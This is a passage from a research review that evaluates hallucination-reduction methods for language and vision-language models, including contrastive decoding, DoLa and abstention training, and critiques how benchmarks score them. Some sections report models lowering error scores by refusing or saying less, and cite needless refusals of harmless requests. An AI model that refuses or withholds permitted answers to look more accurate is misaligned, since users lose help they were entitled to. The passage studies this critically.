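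Their results also conflict with those of Huo and colleagues. With greedy decoding on MSCOCO, Yin and colleagues found that VCD helped on the random questions and hurt on the adversarial ones, but Huo and colleagues found the reverse. Without VCD, the same size of LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.6% on the adversarial questions in one paper and 79.3% in the other, a gap larger than most of the claimed gains. Yin and colleagues' baseline is probably more typical, because their score on the random questions matches Leng and colleagues' greedy result of 87.1%.

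### The plausibility constraint on its own

Yin and colleagues also explain the gains over sampling. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether there was a cell phone in an image that did not contain one. The model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so with ordinary sampling it would wrongly answer "Yes" about one time in 11. With β at 0.1, the constraint removes any answer with a probability below 0.1 × 91.2%, or 9.12%. This removes "Yes", so the model always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding, whether or not the contrast is applied.

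This happens whenever the leading answer to a yes/no question has a probability above about 91%. For less confident answers, both options remain and the model still chooses at random. The constraint alone should therefore recover part of the difference between sampling and greedy decoding, and it does. These are Yin and colleagues' accuracies for LLaVA-1.5:

| | GQA random | MSCOCO random | MSCOCO adversarial |
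|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.8% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD | 86.6% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Sampling with ICD | 85.2% | 85.4% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with SID | 84.9% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Greedy decoding, no method | 89.4% | 87.1% | 83.6% |

On the random MSCOCO questions, the constraint explains only 1.8 of VCD's 4.2-point gain, so Yin and colleagues go too far in writing that it accounts for nearly all of the gains. The rest probably comes from VCD's shift towards "Yes" answers, whose share rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. On the adversarial questions, VCD did worse than the constraint alone. Greedy decoding beat every sampled method except VCD on the random MSCOCO questions.

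The ICD results need checking. In all six sets of questions from MSCOCO and A-OKVQA, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has exactly the same accuracy, F1 and share of "Yes" answers with ICD as with the constraint alone. Either ICD's contrast had almost no effect on this model, or someone entered the same results twice.

### Does the correction target hallucinations?

A decoding method could make a model say "Yes" more often overall and still act most strongly against false "Yes" answers. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested for this using 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5 said "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly about 260 times. For each of these answers, the team measured how far the contrast moved the score of "Yes" relative to "No".

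Their selectivity score is the probability that the method pushes harder against a randomly chosen wrong "Yes" than against a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.49–0.55 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Average push towards "Yes" when "Yes" is wrong | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
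| Average push towards "Yes" when "Yes" is right | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Wrong answers pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) was no more selective than chance, and it made the model more confident in nearly all of its hallucinations. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) shifted answers in the right direction, but by only 0.17 points. The median "Yes" led "No" by 3.16 points, so that shift would rarely change an answer. The test seems sensitive enough, because an artificial correction based on the model's internal information about which objects were present scored about 0.88.

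SID is harder to dismiss. It pushes most wrong answers towards "Yes", but it pushes right answers about twice as hard. Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful, partly because whether an answer was a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's push. But only 7% of the "Yes" answers were wrong, and with groups that unequal, the figure would be only a few percent even if the push were moderately informative. The selectivity score isn't affected by this imbalance, and SID's score of 0.691 is clearly above chance.

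Bendre and colleagues got higher accuracy from a fixed bonus than from contrastive decoding. They added the same number to the score of "Yes" on every question, without using the weakened run. The best bonus, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID.

They chose that bonus using the same questions they scored it on, which gives it a slight advantage. A fairer comparison replaces each method's varying adjustment with that method's average adjustment. This raised VCD's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5% and SID's from 85.9% to 86.4%, and lowered ICD's by only 0.1 points. On POPE, then, the part of VCD and SID that depends on the image lowered accuracy overall.

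Bendre and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5 internally, reading off the answer it would have given at each layer. A simple classifier could tell from layer 8 whether the object was present, and from layer 12 whether the model was hallucinating. VCD's effect peaked only at layer 19. They acknowledge that the delay alone proves little, because a late effect still reaches the output. They analyzed the layers of only one model on one benchmark, so the findings may not apply to newer models or to captions.

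### Captions

Captions are closer to ordinary use than yes/no questions, and a model can't raise its caption scores just by favoring "Yes". The original evidence was limited. Leng and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images, to rate responses on 24 images. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10, again compared with sampling.

Bendre and colleagues used CHAIR on 500 MSCOCO images and three model families, with up to 1,024 new tokens per caption. They did not include ICD. The figures are CHAIR-S, the share of captions that name at least one absent object, so lower is better:

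| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding, no method | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on all three, and CHAIR-I gives the same winner. The constraint alone beat VCD on every model and SID on two of the three. The exception is LLaVA-1.5, where SID did slightly better than the constraint. With 500 captions, chance alone can move a rate near 50% by about four points in either direction, so the order of SID, the constraint and greedy decoding on that model is uncertain. VCD's failure to help LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3 is clearer. (A later section covers whether captions with fewer errors also leave out more of the image.)

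The table's comparison may be unfair to VCD and SID because it pairs them with sampling, while the best-scoring method uses greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues ran a fairer test on LLaVA-1.5, with greedy decoding throughout. CHAIR-S rose from 21.6% without either method to 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID, so both made captions worse. These rates are much lower than Bendre and colleagues' because CHAIR depends heavily on the set-up, but greedy decoding without either method did best in both studies.

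In another test, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the constraint. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 was 57.2% with VCD and 51.4% with the random substitute. It was 51.8% with SID and 51.5% with a substitute matched to SID. If random numbers do as well as the contrast, the contrast is probably not what reduces hallucination.

The random-number substitute scored two points higher than the constraint alone, which scored 53.4%. Random numbers contain no information about the image, so the two should score about the same. The lead is probably luck, which is another reason not to give much weight to small differences in these scores.

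They also counted how often the contrast raised or lowered the scores of absent objects. Among the object words that ended up in captions, all three methods raised the scores of absent objects more often than they lowered them, on every model. That count is biased, because raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear in the caption. A second count avoids most of this bias by including the ten leading candidates at each step. A working method should raise the scores of real objects and lower those of absent ones. Of the nine combinations of model and method, only SID on LLaVA-1.5 clearly did so in the second count, raising the scores of 58.7% of real objects and lowering those of 61.2% of absent ones.

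This and SID's selectivity score suggest that the method captures some real information about LLaVA-1.5's hallucinations. That information has not yet been enough to beat greedy decoding on captions.

### A multiple-choice test

The strongest evidence for some of these methods comes from *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *CONCOR* uses a test designed so that neither the constraint nor a preference for "Yes" can distort the results. Each question pairs a photograph with five objects, only one of which is present, and the model answers with a letter. Some of the absent objects often appear alongside those in the picture, and others rarely do. Each of the 2,000 questions is repeated with the options in five different orders, and the model must get at least three right. Chen and colleagues removed the constraint and also tested AvisC, a method whose weakened run keeps only the image tokens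 with unusually high attention.

| | LLaVA-1.5, 7B | LLaVA-1.5, 13B | InstructBLIP, 7B | InstructBLIP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 71.1% | 87.2% | 47.2% | 21.8% |
| VCD | 69.2% | 85.1% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| ICD | 77.5% | 87.7% | 41.7% | 12.8% |
| SID | 81.5% | 93.0% | 50.1% | 31.6% |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 91.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

7B and 13B are model sizes, in billions of parameters. VCD lowered accuracy on all four models, while SID and AvisC raised it on all four. ICD helped LLaVA-1.5 and hurt InstructBLIP. Some of the gains are large, and a bias towards answering "Yes" cannot explain them.

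However, the baseline is again sampling, and the contrast formula can make sampling less random even if the weakened run contains no useful information. Suppose the weakened run gives all five options the same score. Subtracting that score has no effect on the probabilities, so when α is 1 the formula just doubles the normal scores. If the right answer had a probability of 60% and one other option had 40%, doubling the scores would raise the right answer to 69%, and greedy decoding would raise it to 100%. Requiring three correct answers out of five reduces this effect of randomness but doesn't remove it, so the table needs a row for greedy decoding.

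SID probably does more than make sampling less random. When Chen and colleagues raised the contrast strength α from 1 to 3 on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, SID's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2%. If SID only made sampling less random, the higher α should have improved accuracy. At α = 1, SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, so its contrast apparently contains both useful and harmful information. With the same increase in α, ICD gained 5.7 points and AvisC gained 4.1, which could happen whether or not those methods do more than make sampling less random.

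Success on a multiple-choice test also doesn't guarantee better captions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes free descriptions of images, 46.4% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contained a hallucination. SID lowered this to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, while VCD left it unchanged. AvisC, the best method for the same model on the multiple-choice test, raised it to 48.0%.

### OPERA and HALC

OPERA and HALC, two other decoding methods, often appear in the same comparisons. OPERA modifies beam search by penalising sentences in which the model relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens, and it can go back and choose again. HALC, according to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), contrasts different fields of view within the image to find the words that best match the image.

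Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, compared both with VCD while testing a method of their own. They used CHAIR on 500 MSCOCO images, limited captions to 64 tokens, and averaged three runs. These are the CHAIR-S results:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20.4% | 32.4% | 22.9% |
| Beam search | 19.5% | 30.1% | 20.3% |
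| VCD | 20.3% | 29.0% | 22.8% |
| OPERA | 17.5% | 29.7% | 20.1% |
| HALC | 16.9% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) performs about the same as greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2. It appears to do better on MiniGPT-4, but that improvement is doubtful because CHAIR-I, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, rose slightly from 12.2% to 12.6%.

OPERA beats greedy decoding on all three models, but ordinary beam search is the fairer comparison. OPERA leads beam search by 2.0 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by less than half a point on the other two models. HALC does better, leading beam search by 1.5 to 4.9 points. Dastmalchi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to overstate HALC's results.

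On LLaVA-1.5, though, scores for both HALC and beam search varied by about two points between runs, nearly as much as HALC's lead there. The captions were also short, and hallucinations are more common in long ones. The case against VCD doesn't automatically apply to HALC, but HALC still needs to be tested against beam search on longer captions.

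## Do treated models make fewer errors, or only say less?

Many treated models make fewer errors but also leave out more correct information. Hallucination scores usually count only errors, so a model can lower its score by writing a shorter caption, writing "some furniture" instead of "two chairs and a couch", or refusing to answer.

Suppose a photograph contains ten objects, and two models describe it:

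| | Objects named | Wrong | Error rate | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 | 2/10 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | 0/4 = 0% | 4/10 = 40% |

Model B has a perfect CHAIR score but gives half as much information. Model A might also have made no mistakes if it had named only the four objects it identified with the highest confidence, so Model B may not be any better at recognising objects.

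### Image captions

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) measured errors and coverage for six methods on three image models with about 7 billion parameters each. VCD and M3ID are contrastive methods. AGLA and CAAC adjust how much attention the model gives to parts of the image, while CEI and AFTER change its internal activations, much as steering does.

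The models described 500 MSCOCO photographs, which the team scored with CHAIR and object recall. They also described the 1,004 images in AMBER, a benchmark with detailed human-made lists of what each image contains. AMBER's Hal score is the share of descriptions with a hallucination, and its Cover score is the share of listed objects that a description names. In the MSCOCO results below, the first number in each cell is CHAIR-S (lower is better) and the second is recall (higher is better), both in percent:

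| | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

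Ten of the 18 combinations of method and model lowered CHAIR-S, and nine of those ten also lowered recall. On AMBER, nine combinations lowered Hal, and eight of those nine also lowered Cover. The exception was AFTER on LLaVA-1.5, which lowered Hal from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%.

Fazli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between hallucination rate (CHAIR-S) and recall on CHAIR, and of 0.70 between hallucination rate (Hal) and object coverage (Cover) on AMBER. Both figures match those calculated from LLaVA-NeXT's scores alone, which provide seven points, one for the untreated model and one for each method. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. On CHAIR, the correlation is 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP. On AMBER, it is 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.20 for InstructBLIP, so the pattern is consistent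 across models on CHAIR but not on AMBER.

According to the paper, only CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination while preserving recall. Both are the team's own methods, and the claim holds only for LLaVA-NeXT. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lost 5.2 points of recall and CEI lost 11.0. The team also chose CEI's settings separately for each of the three models, but ran other groups' methods on default settings, even on models their developers had not tested. AFTER had a different advantage because it had learned from AMBER examples before the team tested it on AMBER.

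The contrastive methods, VCD and M3ID, instead raised CHAIR-S on all three models, and they raised recall on the two LLaVA models. Fazli and colleagues think the models describe too much because these methods favour words that depend on the image. But on InstructBLIP, recall fell slightly even as errors rose, so extra detail can't be the whole explanation.

Random sampling may be part of the reason. The team specifies greedy decoding for the untreated models but not for VCD or M3ID, and says that AGLA's code samples by default for some models. In Bendre and colleagues' caption test, sampling alone raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by about seven points over greedy decoding, which is as large as VCD's increase here.

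### Did the methods only remove detail?

Fazli and colleagues call the pattern "risk suppression", meaning that the models avoid errors by making fewer claims. That understates what some of the methods do. If a model left out objects at random, it would drop right and wrong ones in equal proportion, and CHAIR-I would stay the same. But AFTER reduced InstructBLIP's CHAIR-I from 15.9% to 7.6%, so it must have removed a larger share of the wrong objects than of the right ones.

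Assuming that captions mention each object only once, the scores can be used to estimate roughly how many real and absent objects the models named. For every 100 real objects in the photographs, untreated InstructBLIP named 75.7 and also named about 14.3 absent ones. With AFTER, it named 69.4 real objects and about 5.7 absent ones, which is 6.3 fewer real objects and 8.6 fewer absent ones. The trade-off was worse with CEI on LLaVA-1.5, which named 11.0 fewer real objects and about 6.6 fewer absent ones.

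Even AFTER's trade-off may be no better than simply shortening the untreated model's captions. To find out, someone could shorten those captions until they covered as many real objects as the treated ones, then compare the errors. The study doesn't include that test.

Caption length alone is a poor substitute for recall. On LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER produced the longest captions of any method, at 216 tokens compared with 173 for the untreated model, but they named slightly fewer of the real objects that CHAIR counts.

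Some developers now report coverage themselves. *Focus Matters* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, alongside CHAIR. Its method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I from 13.3% to 9.6% while F1 barely changed, from 74.2 to 74.1. A rival method reduced F1 to 71.8. Reporting both measures gives better evidence than CHAIR alone, but F1 can stay steady while coverage falls slightly. If precision is 100% minus CHAIR-I, recall fell by about two points, from 65% to 63%.

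### General ability

A method might also make a model worse at tasks other than naming objects. Fazli and colleagues tested this with MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions split evenly across six areas, including fine-grained perception, logical reasoning and mathematics. Its developers filtered out questions that models could answer without seeing the image.

Of the 18 fine-grained perception results, two improved by more than one point, two improved by 0.4 points, or one question, and 14 got worse. Average accuracy across all six areas rose in five of the 18 cases, and no method raised it on more than one model.

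These results are good evidence that the methods don't improve visual understanding in general, but weaker evidence that they do harm. Each area has only 250 questions, so chance could move a score of 30% by nearly six points either way. The untreated models scored between 27% and 32% on fine-grained perception, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so they had little ability to lose. The 14 declines are also not independent, because the six methods on each model are compared with the same baseline.

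Some of the larger changes are hard to interpret. AGLA lowered LLaVA-1.5's science and technology score from 25.2% to 14.8%, far below chance. Answer-format problems may have contributed. The clearest losses are on InstructBLIP, whose overall accuracy fell from 32.0% to 28.5% with VCD and to 28.3% with CEI.

### The utility-error curve

A language model can reduce errors by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that claims of reduced hallucination often amount to "simply sliding along the existing tradeoff curve". The curve relates a model's error rate to the share of its right answers that it still gives.

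To draw it, researchers first make the model answer every question and give each answer a confidence score. The score might be the probability the model assigned to the answer, or how often it repeats the answer when asked again. They sort the answers by confidence, withhold everything below a threshold, and calculate the error rate and the share of right answers that remain. Moving the threshold gives the rest of the curve. For an invented model and 100 questions, three of the points might be:

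| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 75 | 25 | 25% | 100% |
| The 70 most confident | 60 | 10 | 14% | 80% |
| The 40 most confident | 38 | 2 | 5% | 51% |

Suppose a paper reports that a new method cut this model's error rate from 25% to 5%. If the treated model gives 38 right answers and two wrong ones, a threshold could have achieved the same result. If it gives 57 right answers and three wrong ones, the error rate is still 5%, but the method has made a real improvement by moving the curve itself, since the model keeps 76% of its original right answers instead of 51%.

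When a model withholds low-confidence answers to reduce its error rate, the share of right answers it also withholds depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. That share was about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

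A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold. For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time, its right and wrong answers have the same score.

Yona and colleagues don't count how many papers merely moved along the curve, so "often" is their judgement. They show that on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answer nearly everything and make many errors, while the more cautious ones lose right answers. But this compares different models, and testing the argument properly requires comparing the same model before and after treatment.

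### Training models to abstain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, ran that test on three methods that train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For each trained model, they measured the share of questions it answered, then set a confidence threshold on the original model so that it answered the same share. They scored confidence by how closely the model's repeated answers to a question agreed in meaning.

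The table shows the average error rate among the questions answered. In the last column, the model had training only to answer accurately, and a small classifier that reads its internal activations supplied the confidence score:

| Method | Trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
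| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a threshold on the model they started from. TruthRL did better, so its gain doesn't come only from answering fewer questions. To find out where it comes from, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate into parts:

error rate = u ÷ c − A − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

Here u is the original model's error rate on all questions, and c is the share of questions answered after treatment. A is the net number of wrong answers that the method corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the invented example above, the model answers the 40 questions it is most confident about and declines the other 60, of which it would have got 23 wrong. The error rate on answered questions is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.4 − 0 − (23 ÷ 60) × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 5%.

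D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for the threshold, so TruthRL was no better at choosing which questions to decline. Its advantage came from A, which averaged 5.1% and was positive in all nine combinations of model and question set, so training to abstain had mainly taught the models to answer better. The accuracy-trained alternative is the team's own proposal, and its lead over TruthRL is small. The lead averaged 1.5 points across three versions of TruthRL, and the alternative had lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons.

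Abstention training can also reduce errors with no apparent loss of correct answers. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) studies a memory-saving technique that can discard the part of a document containing the answer. Training a model to notice when this had happened reduced its confident wrong answers from 232 to 7. In all eight conditions tested, the model gave at least as many correct answers as before to questions that were still answerable. A real improvement should show this pattern, though the result comes from the method's own developers and covers a narrow problem.

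Treatments should also be compared with a simple instruction. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated hallucinations on a 50-question test, so the paper's more elaborate system had none left to reduce on those models. The instruction also made the models needlessly refuse 10% of the answerable questions, and these refusals remained in the full system.

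Refusing doesn't always prevent hallucination either. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist. In a manual check of 64 refusals, 11 still contained false information, usually about a related concept. A scorer that treats every refusal as error-free would miss those mistakes.

Safety tests have the same problem, because meaningless text can pass as safe. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 prompts, on which safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

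### How benchmarks score a refusal

A refusal improves a score that counts only errors, but it lowers one that counts only right answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that counting only right answers encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

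The accompanying article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates this with results from SimpleQA, the predecessor of SimpleQA Verified:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but makes nearly three times as many errors. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong, so random declining doesn't explain the newer model's results. o4-mini might have come closer to those results by answering only above a confidence threshold, but checking this requires its utility-error curve.

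Even a score designed to reward caution can mislead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. They define the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it fails to get right, so it leaves out right answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than Grok 4 (26% compared with 64%), but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, and its rate implies that it got about 22% wrong. Grok 4 got 39% right and about 39% wrong. Setting aside partly right answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's.

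The main index of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36. On a later version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. This means that, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 1% and presumably declined most of the rest.

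Larger models can be cautious too. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

Models with equal knowledge can also differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined most of the remaining questions. Its refusals were useful because it avoided many errors while giving as many accurate descriptions as Gemma. Some other models declined about half the questions, and *KGHaluBench* warns that this much caution limits their usefulness.

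### When saying less is better

Saying less can be the right behaviour when errors are costly. A wrong drug dose may do far more harm than an admission of uncertainty, and OpenAI argues that "errors are worse than abstentions" in general. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model how costly an error is. The instructions would set a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer of:

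penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t). This is above zero only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, which is an arithmetic slip.)

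The same reasoning applies to the two captioning models. If a caption earns one point for each real object it mentions and loses k points for each false one, Model A scores 8 − 2k and Model B scores 4, so Model A is better only if k is less than 2. Of OpenAI's two models, the newer one is better if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points, because it gives only slightly fewer right answers.

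Yona and colleagues propose another option, that the model give its answer and say it is uncertain. A reader who can check "probably 1998, but I'm not sure" gets more from it than from a refusal. Yona and colleagues would count only confident errors as hallucinations, so a model could reduce its count to zero by hedging every answer, without getting more of them right. They therefore want the wording to reflect how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again.

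## Do factuality gains from decoding and steering carry over to other language models and tests?

Factuality gains from decoding and steering sometimes carry over to other language models and tests, but they tend to shrink. The evidence mostly concerns two methods from 2023, DoLa and inference-time intervention (ITI). DoLa changes how a model picks each token, and ITI shifts the model's activations. Both try to bring out facts that the model has learned but fails to state, and the support for both comes mainly from results on TruthfulQA.

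### How DoLa works

Language models process text in layers, and the smallest LLaMA model has 32. Normally a model converts only the last layer's output into next-token probabilities. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer's output gives a rough idea of which token the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use the example of a model naming the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, but the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, grows in the later ones. DoLa favours tokens that gain probability late, on the theory that later layers add factual knowledge. For each new token, it takes four steps:

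1. Calculate the next-token probabilities at the last layer and at a set of earlier layers.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
3. Drop any token whose last-layer probability is below a tenth of the leader's. This is the plausibility constraint that the image methods also use.
4. Score the remaining tokens by how much they gained between the two layers:

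score = log P_last(token) − log P_early(token)

Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing the probabilities. Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 45% and "Olympia" 40%, and the chosen early layer gives them 45% and 5%:

Seattle: 0.45 ÷ 0.45 = 1

Olympia: 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8

Greedy decoding would write "Seattle", but DoLa writes "Olympia". As with the image methods, the correction makes the error worse if the wrong word gains probability instead. DoLa needs no second run of the model and slowed generation by only 1–8%.

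### DoLa's original results

Chuang and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA. In the TruthfulQA results below, each cell gives the percentage without DoLa and then with it:

| LLaMA size | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
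| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 points. The gain was largest on the 33B model, even though its share of true answers fell. Without DoLa, that model replied "I have no comment" to 38% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. DoLa cut this to 8%, so much of the gain came from answering more often. Some also came from better accuracy, since the share of its informative answers that were true rose from about 46% to 53%.

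The multiple-choice gains are less secure. On the 7B model, the probability-ratio score rose from 40.6% to 63.8% when the team left out the final step that turns DoLa's scores back into probabilities, but only to 52.2% with that step included, so about half the gain came from an implementation choice. On a simpler measure, how often the model ranks a true answer first, DoLa raised the 7B model's score from 25.6% to 32.2% but changed the larger models' scores by only −1.2 to +0.6 points.

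Gains were also smaller on other tests. On FACTOR, where the model picks the correct continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, it rose by 1 to 4 points.

Chuang and colleagues also tried two models from outside the LLaMA family, with opposite results. On MPT-7B, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.6% to 46.0%, a bigger gain than on any LLaMA model. On GPT-2 Medium, which has about 335 million parameters, FACTOR accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia text. Both final scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The team suspects that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

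### DoLa on summaries and newer models

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, tried DoLa on summarisation while testing a method of their own. Llama 2 13B Chat summarised 175 articles from each of two news collections. Two automatic scorers checked the summaries against the articles. SummaC, which comes in two versions, estimates whether the article supports each sentence, and QAFactEval compares answers to questions about the facts. Higher is better on all of them:

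| | Greedy decoding | DoLa | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC zero-shot | 0.447 | 0.436 | 0.474 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC convolutional | 0.409 | 0.407 | 0.444 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval | 0.595 | 0.586 | 0.637 |
| XSum, SummaC zero-shot | 0.356 | 0.339 | 0.386 |
| XSum, SummaC convolutional | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.395 |
| XSum, QAFactEval | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.616 |

DoLa scored below greedy decoding in all six comparisons, but by no more than 0.02, so it is safest to assume it made no difference. Ordinary beam search scored higher than DoLa in all six. DoLa's failure to help is not surprising, because it is meant to amplify what the model learned in training, while the facts in a summary should come from the article. Malon and Zhu also wanted to test DoLa on Mistral, but the official code did not work with that model.

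*Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared decoding methods, including DoLa. It mainly tested whether a model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones, which matters for any system that withholds doubtful answers. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares the average quality of the remaining answers when the least confident are removed first with the average when the worst are removed first. A perfect ranking scores 100.

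They reported the quality of the answers separately, and only for three models. The table gives both results for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Quality here is word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Quality: greedy → DoLa | Confidence ranking: greedy → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
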